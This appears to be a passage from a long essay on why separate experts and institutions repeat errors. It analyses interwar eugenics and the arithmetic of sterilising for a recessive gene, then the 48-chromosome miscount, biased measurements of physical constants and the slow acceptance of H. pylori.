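Some British critics came from within the eugenics movement. J. B. S. Haldane, a geneticist who later became a Communist, thought science justified what Americans did in the name of eugenics about as much as the gospels justified the Inquisition. Lancelot Hogben, of the London School of Economics, wrote in 1931 that the organised movement was a home for snobbery, colour prejudice and anti-Semitism.

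Aylward and colleagues trace part of the disagreement among British geneticists to where they had studied. Cambridge students before the First World War learned genetics from William Bateson and Punnett, who taught that genes determine characteristics. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a lifelong eugenicist, read Bateson's textbook there. W. F. R. Weldon, a biometrician, was the dominant influence at Oxford. He stressed that heredity and environment interact as an organism develops, and younger colleagues continued to teach this view after he died in 1906. Haldane attended the lectures of one of them, Edwin Goodrich, who taught that every visible characteristic is both inherited and acquired. The biologist Julian Huxley, another Oxford student, learned the same lesson. In 1924 Haldane wrote that only investigation could show how far heredity accounted for mental differences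 between the children of different social classes.

If this account is right, graduates of the two universities had learned different assumptions and so were less likely to make the same mistake about heredity, which provided some of the statistical independence that premise 2 requires. The evidence is thin because it rests on a few famous men who also differed in politics. Fisher was a conservative, while Haldane and Huxley were on the left. Hogben doesn't fit the account, since he had studied at Cambridge. The independence was also limited to factual questions. Cambridge students were already meeting in a eugenics society in 1911, and Oxford founded its own in 1913, with Haldane on the first council.

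### Institutions that refused

The clearest objection to the moral judgments behind eugenics came from the Catholic Church. In the encyclical *Casti connubii* of December 1930, Pope Pius XI declared that governments have no direct power over the bodies of their subjects and may not mutilate people who have committed no crime, for eugenic or any other reasons. His argument did not depend on how feeblemindedness was inherited. He accepted that advice intended to produce healthier children was reasonable, as long as nobody prevented people from marrying on such grounds. The Church could object in this way because it drew its view of what states may do from a source that geneticists and social reformers did not share. The writer G. K. Chesterton had attacked the movement in *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922, the year he became a Catholic.

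In July 1931 the British House of Commons voted 167 to 89 against a bill to legalise the voluntary sterilisation of "mental defectives". The Eugenics Society had campaigned for the bill and had distributed thousands of copies of a paper in which Fisher estimated the benefits of sterilisation. The vote kept eugenic sterilisation out of British law, but it does not show that most members had rejected hereditarianism. They left the 1913 Act and its powers of confinement in place. In 1934 a government committee that included Fisher recommended legalising voluntary sterilisation, but no government acted on the advice.

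Harvard's refusal is easier to interpret because Lombardo found the letters. James Ewing Mears, a Philadelphia surgeon, left the university money to teach eugenics, particularly the "treatment of the defective and criminal classes by surgical procedures". Mears objected to vasectomy because he wanted an operation that would end sexual desire as well as fertility. Harvard received a cheque for $56,000, and in 1926 its president, A. Lawrence Lowell, asked two of the university's geneticists what to do with the money.

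Neither Edward East nor William Castle opposed eugenics. East had warned in a book that charity towards "imbeciles" would lead to national decadence, and Castle had written *Genetics and Eugenics*, the textbook used in most American college courses in biology and genetics. East told Lowell that Mears had written more about the subject than he had studied it, and advised against taking the money if Harvard had to give special emphasis to surgical sterilisation. Castle said that the university could make good use of funds for eugenics, but should refuse them if it had to advocate particular conclusions. Harvard's lawyers added that it would be in questionable taste to take the money and then not teach what Mears believed, and the university returned it.

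Harvard's officials refused the money to defend their right to decide what the university taught. Organisational independence gave them that right, and they used it to go on teaching eugenics in their own way. Harvard privately assured another possible donor that it had "no general objection" to teaching the subject. The refusal might still have looked like a rebuke to the court, because newspapers reported it in May 1927, in the same week as *Buck v. Bell*. Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia eventually got the money, after insisting on the same freedom.

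In 1934 the Genetical Society, the professional body of British geneticists, voted against leaving its committee free to comment on scientific questions about heredity that arose in the press. *The Times* had quoted a Nazi official who defined a Jew as anyone with more than 10 per cent "Jewish blood". E. C. Richardson, a rabbit breeder who belonged to the Society, wanted it to state publicly that inheritance does not work by percentages of blood. Haldane, its president, publicly opposed the Nazis, but he doubted that such a letter was the Society's business, and he told Richardson that splitting the Society would do more harm than protesting would do good. Richardson proposed the motion at the annual meeting in June, and it lost by ten votes to five.

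Richardson had asked the geneticists to correct an error of fact in their own field, not to take a position on what states may do. The Royal Anthropological Institute had already sent *The Times* a letter against Nazi race biology. Only fifteen people voted, and their reasons may have varied. Even so, the episode shows that members of an institution can recognise an error and still do nothing to correct it because they value the institution's unity more. The Society's president thought Nazi race theory was nonsense, but nobody outside would have learned that from the Society's silence.

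### Did scientists ever have a consensus?

Oreskes argues that scientists never had a consensus in favour of eugenics. Ossar, who reviewed *Why Trust Science?*, lists some of the contemporary critics she relies on: the anthropologists Boas and Margaret Mead, the biologists Haldane, Huxley and Hermann Muller, and the physicist J. D. Bernal. Oreskes holds that well-informed dissent usually means there was no consensus, so on her view such a list is nearly enough to establish the point.

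At least four of these six people supported eugenics in some form. Huxley belonged to the Eugenics Society, and in 1927 he signed a letter urging other members of the Genetical Society to join it. Haldane took the value of a socially responsible eugenics for granted throughout his career, but complained that the existing movement defended the privileges of the rich. Muller moved to the Soviet Union in 1933, and in 1936 he wrote to Stalin proposing a programme of eugenic artificial insemination, according to *The politics of human heredity in the USSR, 1920–1940*. History Reclaimed counts Bernal, along with Muller and Haldane, among the prominent left-wing defenders of eugenics. These men can fairly be cited as critics of American research and American laws, but they are poor evidence that scientists rejected the idea of improving the population's heredity.

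Historians who place eugenics at the centre of the profession usually mean that broader idea. After the Second World War, scientists and historians commonly dismissed interwar eugenics as a pseudoscience that had attracted cranks. In the 1970s the historian Bernard Norton and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie challenged this view by studying Fisher. During the First World War the Eugenics Education Society paid Fisher £100 a year for a quarter of his working time. He wrote several of his early papers in its offices, including the 1918 paper that reconciled Mendelian genetics with the biometricians' statistics. The first two presidents of the Genetical Society, Balfour and Punnett, who served from 1919 to 1932, also had ties to the eugenics movement.

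The two sides can both be right, because geneticists agreed more on some layers than on others. Jennings's account suggests that leading geneticists had no consensus on the single gene for feeblemindedness by 1924, and perhaps never had one. Broader hereditarianism had more support, but by the 1930s it faced serious opposition from geneticists on the left. Scientists also disagreed about policy. Castle spoke in favour of sterilisation but generally opposed coercive laws, while Fisher wanted voluntary sterilisation and Pearson wanted standards for segregation. Geneticists seem to have come closest to a consensus on the value layer, since people who disagreed about nearly everything else accepted it. Nobody surveyed them, however, so historians have had to infer opinion from the letters and publications of prominent scientists.

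Ossar doubts that scientific objections to eugenics can be separated from political ones, and gives Muller as an example. Because Muller was a socialist, he was quick to notice that social conditions could explain differences that eugenicists put down to genes. This is a good reason to want scientists with varied politics. But although Muller's politics helped him see a flaw in the evidence, his objection was still to the evidence, and a conservative could have checked it without sharing his politics. His socialism gave him no reason to doubt that a state should improve human heredity, and he thought a socialist state would do it best.

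Membership lists are an unreliable guide to who supported eugenics and who objected to it. Bateson never joined the Eugenics Education Society, and he said so when he gave its annual lecture in 1921. He thought geneticists should keep their distance so that they could pursue knowledge for its own sake, and he compared alliances between pure and applied science to the mating of spiders, in which one partner tends to get eaten. But in the same lecture he praised the movement's purpose as noble.

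## Whether eugenics was a mistake of fact, of calculation or of morals

A popular account of eugenics, common in genetics textbooks, is that it was a mistake in arithmetic. According to this account, eugenicists hoped to eliminate feeblemindedness by stopping feebleminded people from having children, and geneticists then calculated that this would take thousands of years. If this account is right, anyone who knew school algebra could have corrected the mistake with a short calculation.

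### The arithmetic of a recessive gene

Davenport blamed feeblemindedness on a recessive faulty gene, meaning one that affects only people who inherit it from both parents. People who inherit it from one parent are carriers.

Let q be the share of copies of the gene in the population that are faulty, and p = 1 − q the share that are sound. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, each child's two copies are like two random draws from this pool. A share q² of children then get two faulty copies and are affected, 2pq get one and are carriers, and p² get none. These are the Hardy–Weinberg proportions, which the English mathematician G. H. Hardy and the German doctor Wilhelm Weinberg published separately in 1908. Hardy (1908) warned that he had considered only the simplest case, and that anything other than purely random mating would give different results.

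If 1 person in 100 is affected, then q² = 0.01 and q = 0.1. Carriers make up 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the population, or 18 for every affected person, and together have nine-tenths of the faulty copies.

Now suppose that no affected person has children. The next generation's parents are the p² with no faulty copy and the 2pq carriers, who together make up p² + 2pq = p(1 + q) of the population. Half of the carriers' copies are faulty, so the faulty share among the parents is

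pq / p(1 + q) = q / (1 + q)

With q = 0.1, the new share is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. Squaring this gives an incidence of 0.83%, which is 17.4% lower than before. After n generations of the same policy, the faulty share is q/(1 + nq), so three generations reduce the incidence by about 41%. When the condition is rarer, a larger proportion of faulty copies is hidden in carriers, so the policy achieves less.

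| Affected at the start | Carriers | Fall in one generation | Fall in three generations | Generations needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 17.4% | 40.8% | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.1% | 6.0% | 16.6% | 68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.7% | 216 |

### Punnett and Fisher

Punnett published the figures in the last column in 1917, after taking advice from Hardy, a fellow of the same Cambridge college. He put the proportion of feebleminded people in the United States at 3 per 1,000 and argued that reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years (Bodmer and colleagues, 2021, *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*). Punnett was a eugenicist himself, but opponents of sterilisation soon took up his numbers. The Central Association for Mental Welfare used them in pamphlets, and critics cited them at a British Medical Association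 debate in 1923. At another medical debate, recorded in *Sterilization of the Unfit*, H. H. Carleton called sterilisation "merely pruning the periphery" because, he said, the gene was probably recessive and had long ago spread through the common stock.

Fisher replied in the *Eugenics Review* in 1924. He accepted Punnett's algebra but gave the percentage fall in each generation instead of the number of generations needed for each tenfold fall. On Punnett's assumptions, the public expense and private misery of feeblemindedness would fall by over 17% in a single generation. For a starting frequency of 3 per 1,000, Fisher still expected a fall of over 11%, though the formula gives only 10%. Sterilisation could not eliminate a recessive condition in any reasonable time, as Punnett's figures show, but it could make a common one noticeably rarer within a lifetime, as Fisher's show. Fisher added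 that eugenicists had never needed to eliminate the last case.

The real error was Punnett's assumption that a single recessive gene caused what doctors then called feeblemindedness. Fisher borrowed the assumption for his own calculation, but in the same article he called it "extremely rash" to suppose that there was only one main factor. He also rejected the assumption of random mating. He argued that feebleminded people often had children with each other and that, on the recessive theory, all of those children would be affected, so sterilisation would work faster than Punnett thought.

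In 1930 the Eugenics Society made Fisher's 17% the centrepiece of its campaign for a sterilisation bill. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) describes how the society's president, Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for a pamphlet that was "technical and rather difficult to understand", with a formula or two, to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they assumed. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold, unimpressed, estimated from years of work with patients and their families that only about one in twenty certified "defectives" had parents who were also certified. Sterilising everyone certified could therefore reduce the numbers by 5% at most, and a voluntary scheme would achieve less.

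Tredgold's estimate was in effect a test of the model. An affected child gets one faulty copy from each parent. If 1 person in 100 is affected, each of those copies has a one in ten chance of coming from an affected parent, so 1 − 0.9² = 19% of affected people should have at least one affected parent. Tredgold's figure was about a quarter of that. The comparison is rough, since some affected parents had probably never come to a doctor's attention, and the prediction would be lower if the condition were rarer. But by the end of 1930 the Society had decided to leave the 17% out of its next pamphlet, though it still took its bill to Parliament the following July.

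### Why the calculation changed few minds

The historian Diane Paul and the evolutionary geneticist Hamish Spencer rejected the arithmetical account in a 1998 essay, "Did Eugenics Rest on an Elementary Mistake?" Paul summarises their reasons in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*. Geneticists understood the consequences of the Hardy–Weinberg proportions by the early 1920s, yet Germany, Japan and several other countries passed compulsory sterilisation laws between 1933 and 1940. The geneticists who pointed out those consequences, Edward East and then Punnett, were eugenicists themselves. The consequences also did not show that sterilisation was pointless, especially since eugenicists thought feeblemindedness was common.

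In 1912 Davenport promised that segregating "defectives" for a single generation would reduce their number to practically nothing. Informed eugenicists had stopped claiming this by the 1920s, but Paul found no committed eugenicist who changed sides because of the calculation. Even Jennings, who had criticised Davenport's genetics and did much to explain the theorem to the public, wrote around 1930 that although sterilisation might remove only a small proportion of the defective genes, "every case saved is a gain".

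Algebra cannot refute that sentence, but it can show how many sterilisations each gain would require. If 1 person in 100 is affected and the population is stable, surgeons must sterilise about six people to prevent one case in the next generation. If 1 in 10,000 is affected, they must sterilise about fifty. Whether that is a gain depends on how much the operations matter to the people who undergo them, which Jennings's sentence leaves out. A. G. Morison, who spoke in the same debate as Carleton, considered a different harm. He calculated that preventing 100 cases of mental deficiency would also prevent the births of 200 normal children.

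The theorem could even support a larger programme, because if carriers have most of the faulty copies, a determined eugenicist has a reason to look for them. Paul thinks most people in the 1920s drew this conclusion. Laughlin's model sterilisation law already covered carriers. Haldane, in *Heredity and Politics*, quotes its definition of a "potential parent of socially inadequate offspring", which included anyone if at least half of their possible children would carry genes for an inferior quality, even if the children did not show it. Carriers of a recessive gene pass it to half their children on average. For a condition that affected 1 person in 100, the law would have covered nearly a fifth of the population.

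By the 1970s the same theorem seemed obvious proof that eugenics was futile. Paul's explanation is that "what changed were our values". She admits that her evidence comes mostly from a handful of famous geneticists, who may not have been typical. She also accepts that discoveries can take a long time to affect practice, a point made by the historian Nils Roll-Hansen, who gives science more credit for the decline of eugenics. These are serious problems for a theory of why eugenics declined, but they matter less for the narrower question of whether it rested on a miscalculation, because East, Fisher and Jennings all knew the correct result and did not regard it as a decisive objection.

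### Buchanan's case for factual error

A miscalculation is only one kind of factual mistake, and the philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks that other factual mistakes explain much of what went wrong. In *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2007) he argues against a common diagnosis, that eugenicists sacrificed the rights of individuals to the general good. He sums up the usual remedy as "More Kant, less Bentham!", meaning more respect for each person and less adding up of benefits. His own argument goes roughly as follows:

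1. Coercive negative eugenics was a grave wrong.
2. Many of its defenders believed in individual rights. They thought that rights could give way in an emergency, that society was entitled to defend itself, or that the people they wanted to sterilise did not have full moral status.
3. These justifications seemed to apply because of false beliefs about heredity, the danger to society and the people concerned.
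4. Most people took those beliefs from experts and institutions that they had reason to trust, since nobody can personally check more than a little of what they believe.
5. False beliefs can therefore lead people with sound principles to do great wrong.
6. So ethics must study how institutions produce and spread beliefs, as well as which principles are sound.

Buchanan calls this study social moral epistemology. Two years later, in *Philosophy and public policy*, Buchanan (2009) described the process as the "subversion of morality" and argued that individuals and institutions need special virtues to protect them against it.

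If he is right, a moral error can have the same common causes as a factual one. A textbook that misleads every college about heredity may also mislead them about whom the state may sterilise. Correcting the textbook should then help to correct the moral error too.

A group of philosophers and bioethicists discussed the article on a blog, the University at Buffalo's *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2020). Phil Reed doubted the second premise. In his view, Buchanan had shown that the justifications were compatible with believing in rights, but not that the people who used them took rights seriously. Overriding someone's rights because the stakes are high still puts the general good first, he argued, and eugenicists were suspiciously quick to see a catastrophe. Reed also wondered whether the talk of catastrophe was just a rationalisation. If it was, people believed in the danger because they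 favoured the policy, and correcting the belief might have changed little.

Stephen Kershnar objected to the conclusion because he saw no evidence that closer institutional scrutiny of dangerous ideas would have worked better than ordinary academic debate. He pointed out that somebody has to decide which ideas are dangerous. A committee that vetted ideas about heredity in 1925 could easily have been full of eugenicists.

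The third premise has another weakness. Whether society faces an emergency is largely a factual question, but whether a person with low intelligence has weaker rights is not. Someone could know every fact about Carrie Buck, the woman Virginia sterilised after *Buck v. Bell*, and still think her wishes counted for less.

Many supporters of sterilisation also appear not to have depended on the false genetics. According to Paul, advocates of the laws generally didn't care whether heredity or environment caused feeblemindedness, because they thought that institutions were expensive and that feebleminded people made bad parents. A piece in The Spectator (1926) said that a feebleminded mother harmed her children's upbringing, and that "on this account alone" feebleminded people should be forbidden to become parents. In *Feeble-mindedness*, a review of Goddard's work, the editor of the *Journal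 of Heredity* acknowledged the growing view that visible traits are complex, but called this a question "of secondary importance". He still thought feeblemindedness was largely hereditary and wanted society to act. Buchanan could reply that it was also a factual mistake to believe that all these people were incapable of bringing up a child. That seems fair, but it means that correcting the genetics would not have been enough.

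### If the genetics had been true

Other writers think the root of the wrong was moral, though they disagree about what it was. First Things' *Rationalizing Eugenics* traces it to contempt, arguing that eugenicists claimed the right to declare some human beings inferior to others and that oppression followed naturally. Kershnar thinks the problem was simply coercion.

One way to test these views against Buchanan's is to imagine that Davenport had been right that a single recessive gene caused feeblemindedness, and that doctors could diagnose it without error and predict accurately which couples would have affected children. Would the state then have been entitled to sterilise people against their will? Astral Codex Ten's dialogue *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* describes how officials sterilised Buck's sister merely for being related to her, but it says the forced sterilisations would have been no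 better if every case of disability had been real. Most people today would probably agree. If so, the false genetics cannot be the main reason the sterilisations were wrong.

The reverse test keeps the doubtful genetics but lets people refuse. Something like this happened in England in late 1930, when a man whom Aylward and McGuire call Mr H wrote to the Eugenics Society. He had been born with deformed hands and feet, and although doctors had assured him that he would not pass this on, his sixth child had almost the same condition. He wanted an operation to prevent this from happening again. The Society found a surgeon in Leicester, members of its council paid the bill, and he had the operation in February 1931. The Society had much the same aim as the officials in Virginia, but Mr H had asked for the operation. People who think the wrong lay in coercion and people who think it lay in contempt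 both condemn what happened in Virginia. The first group will find little to object to in Mr H's case, but the second may still object to the Society's reasons for helping him.

Some people objected on moral grounds at the time. A medical editorial, *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913), accepted that insanity and feeblemindedness were hereditary and that people should not pass them on, but objected that sterilisation would take away a natural right "as old as the human race". It called sterilisation a step towards the Spartan practice of leaving deformed babies to die. Pius XI's 1930 argument did not depend on the genetics either. In the 1931 Commons debate, some opponents of the bill doubted that people whom doctors had labelled mentally deficient could knowingly consent. These examples count against the idea that false beliefs made the moral error unavoidable, since people who shared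 many of those beliefs avoided it.

In 1938 Haldane objected to compulsory sterilisation because he did not believe that existing knowledge of heredity justified it. But he thought, and hoped, that further knowledge might "fully justify" applying to people some of the measures that had improved domestic animals. He noted that Laughlin's law would interfere with individual liberty more than moderate socialism would, but added that this might be necessary in the interests of the race. Haldane was right about the state of the science, but he might have dropped his opposition if Davenport had been proved right.

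This does not entirely refute Buchanan, because the test concerns what made coercive sterilisation wrong, and he is largely asking how so many people came to support it. Fewer legislators would probably have voted for the laws if they had not believed that the population was degenerating. It seems likely that the false beliefs gave people a reason to act and that a weak regard for the rights of those affected let them act on it. According to Sparrow's *A not so new eugenics*, writers who defend a new, voluntary eugenics tend to describe the old kind as both "unscientific" and "coercive". People discover these two faults in very different ways.

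### How each kind of error comes to light

Observations can contradict a factual claim. Heron could embarrass Davenport by finding 15 exceptions among 22 cases, and Tredgold's figure of one in twenty helped to get the 17% figure removed from the Eugenics Society's pamphlet within months. Neither man had to change anyone's mind about what the state may do. Fisher's opponents and supporters wanted different policies, but they could agree on what would make the 17% figure wrong.

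It is much harder to say what observation would count against "every case saved is a gain". The 1913 editorial argued by comparison with Sparta, relying on readers to recoil. A critic can also look for inconsistencies, or ask the people a policy would affect what they want. But these methods persuade only people who already share some of the critic's values, and there is no agreed procedure for those who don't. The same problem arises in checking an AI system's moral claims.

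The Buffalo discussion shows how such a disagreement can outlast the factual errors. Kershnar opposed coercion in general, but he argued that it is not wrong to sterilise people with severe cognitive disabilities, who cannot validly consent to pregnancy, particularly if their guardians consent. He said it was irrelevant whether Carrie Buck was really disabled. Another participant, David H., replied that sterilisation damages a healthy body to prevent the birth of what may be a healthy child, whom relatives could help to raise. Both had access to the same genetics, which had advanced for a century since Davenport. Part of their dispute was factual, such as how likely the children were to be disabled, but they also disagreed about whether bodily integrity matters in itself, which no study of inheritance could settle.

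This limits how much having many institutions helps to correct a moral error, because even if one of them gets the answer right, the others have to recognise that it has. Tredgold could tell his critics to count the parents for themselves. Catholics who objected to sterilisation had no comparable way to convince a geneticist who rejected the Church's authority, and the geneticist could dismiss their objection as religious doctrine without finding any fault in it.

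Correcting the facts can also leave a campaign's aims intact. After its defeat in Parliament, the Eugenics Society stopped relying on predictions about mental deficiency. It argued instead that sterilisation should be available to the poor as well as the rich, and used letters from people like Mr H as evidence. This argument was fairer and much harder to attack with statistics. But Carlos Blacker, the Society's general secretary, told Mr H that the defeated bill had only been the "thin end of a wedge", and that the Society had always intended to follow it with a law covering hereditary diseases and defects more widely.

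## How separate laboratories come to repeat one wrong result

From the early 1920s until 1956, biologists in several countries gave the wrong number of chromosomes in a human cell, and many of them had counted for themselves. The number is a matter of fact that anyone with a microscope and good slides can check, so if rivals reliably catch any kind of mistake, they should catch this kind.

### Forty-eight chromosomes

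Chromosomes are the thread-like bodies in a cell's nucleus that carry its genes. Biologists can count them only while a cell is dividing, when they become short and thick. In 1912 the Belgian gynaecologist Hans de Winiwarter counted 47 in cells from testes and 48 in cells from ovaries. He thought men had one fewer because he had missed the Y chromosome, which Theophilus Painter found at the University of Texas a few years later.

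*The Y-Chromosome in Mammals* (Painter, 1921) reported chromosome counts of 45 to 48 in tissue from three men castrated at a Texas state institution. Painter had so far found only 46 in the clearest cells. He expected an even number because the X and Y form a pair, but he left open whether it was 46 or 48. He offered to send samples to any experienced cytologist who wanted to check.

Painter settled on 48 chromosomes in his full account of 1923. Glass (1990) explains in *Theophilus Shickel Painter* that Painter relied on what he took to be his "best cell". Winiwarter had counted 47 and missed the Y chromosome, so Painter's correct discovery of the Y may have made the wrong total of 48 look more plausible. According to Distillations' *Joe Hin Tjio Counts Chromosomes* (2024), the count helped refute one racist theory of the time, since Painter found the same number in Black and white men.

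Painter's slides were very hard to read. Cytologists of the time embedded tissue in paraffin wax, cut it into thin slices and stained it. The blade cut through many cells, the dyes darkened other material as well as the chromosomes, and the chromosomes lay in clumps. The geneticist T. C. Hsu later re-examined some of the slides and found them so poor that, Glass writes, it was a marvel Painter could get a clear count from any cell.

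Painter knew that a single count could mislead. In his work on monkeys he recommended checking the number in ordinary male cells against the halved number in developing sperm, the behaviour of the X and Y, and the number in females. But a cytologist who made all these observations on the same kind of slide could make the same kind of mistake in each. In 1934 a cytologist in Japan counted 48 chromosomes in a man's cells and 24 after the division that halves them, which agreed with each other even though the correct numbers are 46 and 23.

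Glass suggests that Painter's patients may really have had extra chromosomes, which are more common in people with mental disorders. This seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because other laboratories counted 48 chromosomes in other people. Ferguson-Smith (2015) reports in *History and evolution of cytogenetics* that 40 or more studies confirmed 48 over the next 33 years.

Bad slides can make a careful person miscount, but they don't explain why so many people got the same wrong number. Better slides were not enough to correct the count either, as Hsu's own work shows. In 1952 he reported 48 chromosomes in all four skin cells he counted and in 91 of 124 spleen cells, according to Balderman and Lichtman's *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* (2011). He counted 46 in only 11 of the spleen cells. Random miscounts would have scattered around the true number,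 46, instead of clustering at 48.

Hsu discovered by accident that washing cells in a weak salt solution made their chromosomes spread apart. Makino and Hughes independently discovered the same treatment the same year. Ferguson-Smith notes that all three still got the number of chromosomes wrong.

### Forty-six

Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, at the University of Lund in Sweden, improved Hsu's method. They grew lung cells from four human embryos and added colchicine, a drug that stops cells in the middle of dividing, which gave them many more cells to count. They shortened the salt treatment to a minute or two because they thought it blurred the chromosomes. Then they pressed the cells flat instead of slicing them, sometimes one at a time under the microscope so they could see that no chromosome escaped.

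Tjio and Levan, in *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956), reported 46 chromosomes in 261 of 265 cells. They also often saw lower numbers, but judged those cells to be damaged and disregarded them. A sceptic could ask whether they were discarding inconvenient counts, as others may have done before them, but leaving out low counts can't explain why they almost never found 48, which Hsu had found in nearly three-quarters of his spleen cells.

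Tjio and Levan's paper reports that three other researchers in Sweden, Eva Hansen-Melander, Yngve Melander and Stig Kullander, had studied human liver cells the previous spring and repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes. They suspended the project because they couldn't find all 48. Levan had once found a human cell with 48 chromosomes and had naturally taken it to be normal. Tjio and Levan also re-examined an excellent photograph by Hsu, which the Oxford botanist Cyril Darlington had printed in a 1953 book. They thought that it, like many other published photographs, fitted 46 better than 48.

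The evidence against a human chromosome count of 48 was already public, and any reader could have checked it with a pencil. Balderman and Lichtman report that several other scientists had also found 46 and assumed their technique was at fault.

A lack of reward for finding the error is an unlikely explanation. According to Distillations, Tjio threatened to destroy the slides and photographs unless his name came first on the paper, and historians still disagree about who made the discovery. In *50 years after*, Arnason (2006) used the laboratory's logbook to argue that Levan probably made the first tentative counts of 46 just before Christmas 1955, and that Tjio made the first conclusive slides in early January. The three liver researchers could have claimed credit for the discovery months earlier, but didn't because they took their result for a failure.

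Cytologists changed their minds quickly after Tjio and Levan published. Charles Ford and John Hamerton found 23 pairs in cells from testes before the end of 1956, which answered the worry that the number might differ between tissues. Hsu corrected his count in 1957. Makino, who had also miscounted in 1952, later led a much larger study, *A further survey of the chromosomes in the Japanese* (Makino, Kikuchi and colleagues, 1962), which found 46 chromosomes in 6,344 of 6,596 cells.

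### Checking only the surprising results

Laboratories can repeat a wrong result without anyone copying or cheating if they check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. Suppose the slides are so poor that an honest count gives 46 chromosomes six times in ten and 48 four times in ten. A cytologist who expects 48 accepts it as soon as it appears. A count of 46 looks as if chromosomes were lost, so the cytologist prepares another slide, and reports 46 only after getting it three times in a row. The chance of that is 0.6³, or about 22%, so about 78% of such laboratories would report 48, even though each slide was more likely to give 46.

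A shared expectation of the wrong number makes each laboratory more likely to miscount than to count correctly, so every extra laboratory makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Without that expectation, the majority of a large number of laboratories would almost certainly be right. Readers can't detect the bias from the published totals alone, because laboratories don't publish the slides they discard.

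Physicists have left a better record of this problem because they publish an uncertainty with each measurement, and later physicists can check it against a more precise value. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff made this check in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), with measurements of the speed of light from 1875 to 1958 and successive recommended values of other constants. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors.

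The speed of light is 299,792 kilometres per second. In 1926 Albert Michelson measured it as 299,796, with a stated uncertainty of 4, a range that included the true value. But four measurements published between 1928 and 1941 gave 299,778, 299,774, 299,768 and 299,776. They lay within 10 km/s of one another, and all were at least 14 km/s too low. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled the standard tables of constants, recommended 299,776 with an uncertainty of 4. His value was too low by about 16 km/s, four times that uncertainty. New methods based on radar and microwaves corrected the figure after the Second World War.

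Birge described how measurements from separate laboratories can cluster around a wrong value. A new apparatus usually has faults, and a result far from the accepted value is a good sign of one. The experimenter finds and corrects faults one by one, and stops when the result comes close to the accepted value. Each correction may be justified, but stopping at that point biases the result toward the accepted value, and the stated uncertainty does not include this bias.

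Separate laboratories can also repeat an error because they use the same wrong input. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching tiny drops of oil move through air, and his calculation depended on the viscosity of air raised to the power 1.5. His figure for the viscosity was about 0.4% too low, which made the charge about 0.6% too low. A physicist who used the same viscosity would have repeated the error without ever having heard of Millikan's result. Richard Feynman, in a well-known 1974 account, instead said that later physicists raised the value only gradually because they were reluctant to differ from Millikan. Measurements with X-rays and crystals, which didn't involve air, helped to expose the error.

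These two causes need different remedies. Experimenters can avoid ending their checks too soon by hiding the final result from themselves until the checks are finished, as many physicists now do. Hiding the result would not have corrected the value used for the air's viscosity. Fixing that error required a different method or a new measurement of the viscosity.

### Bacteria in the stomach

Doctors had good reasons to think that too much acid caused peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. Acid damages tissue, and treatments that reduced it helped ulcers heal. Acid also kills most bacteria, so it seemed reasonable to assume that none could live in the stomach for long.

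In 1940 the American doctors A. Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron reported spiral bacteria in more than a third of 35 stomachs that surgeons had partly removed. Eddy Palmer, an American army gastroenterologist, tested such reports in 1954 by sampling the stomach linings of 1,180 patients, and found no spiral bacteria in any of them. He concluded that the earlier findings were contamination, probably by bacteria from the mouth that had multiplied after death or damage to the tissue.

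Palmer's sample of 1,180 patients was large enough to rule out bad luck. If even one patient in ten had carried the bacterium, the chance of choosing only patients without it would have been about 1 in 10⁵⁴. But he had used the everyday tissue stain, which shows this bacterium poorly, whereas Freedberg and Barron had used silver, which makes it stand out. A stain that fails to show the bacterium in one patient will tend to fail in the next, so Palmer's 1,180 results counted as close to one independent observation. Testing another thousand patients at a second hospital with the same stain would have added very little evidence.

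Later doctors saw the bacterium but misidentified it. In 1975 Howard Steer and Duncan Colin-Jones in England found bacteria in most of the gastric ulcer patients they examined. When they tried to grow the bacteria, they got a common hospital contaminant instead, which gave them a reason to dismiss the real bacteria they had seen under the microscope.

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria on inflamed stomach tissue in 1979 and began to look for them with a silver stain. Barry Marshall, a young doctor, joined him in 1981. Their first attempts to grow the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, failed because it grows slowly and the laboratory routinely threw away culture plates after two days. Over the Easter holiday of 1982, the staff left some plates for longer, and colonies appeared.

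In 1983, an Australian medical society turned down Marshall's proposed talk on the bacterium. The next year, he and Warren published their main study in *The Lancet*. They had found the bacterium in 58 of 100 patients having a stomach examination, including all 13 with ulcers in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. Marshall then swallowed a culture of the bacterium and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer.

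Many gastroenterologists remained unconvinced, and at first their doubts were defensible. The bacterium was common in people without ulcers, and it might have settled in tissue already damaged. Marshall's experiment showed that it could inflame a healthy stomach, but evidence that removing it cured ulcers was still missing.

In a trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, duodenal ulcers came back within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacterium Helicobacter pylori after treatment, compared with 21% of those who had lost it. Those two groups might have differed in other ways. A trial in Vienna was more convincing because it assigned treatments at random. Enno Hentschel and colleagues (1993) gave 104 patients an acid-reducing drug plus either antibiotics or dummy pills. Ulcers returned in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the others. In February 1994 a panel convened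 by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection.

Doctors were slow to act on the evidence. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 75% of American ulcer patients in 1995 were still getting mainly acid-reducing drugs, and only 5% were getting antibiotics. Experts took about ten years to change their minds after the *Lancet* study, though much of that time was spent on necessary trials. The earlier delay is harder to excuse, because any hospital with a silver stain could have repeated Freedberg and Barron's observation in the forty years between their report and Warren's work.

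### Copying earlier choices

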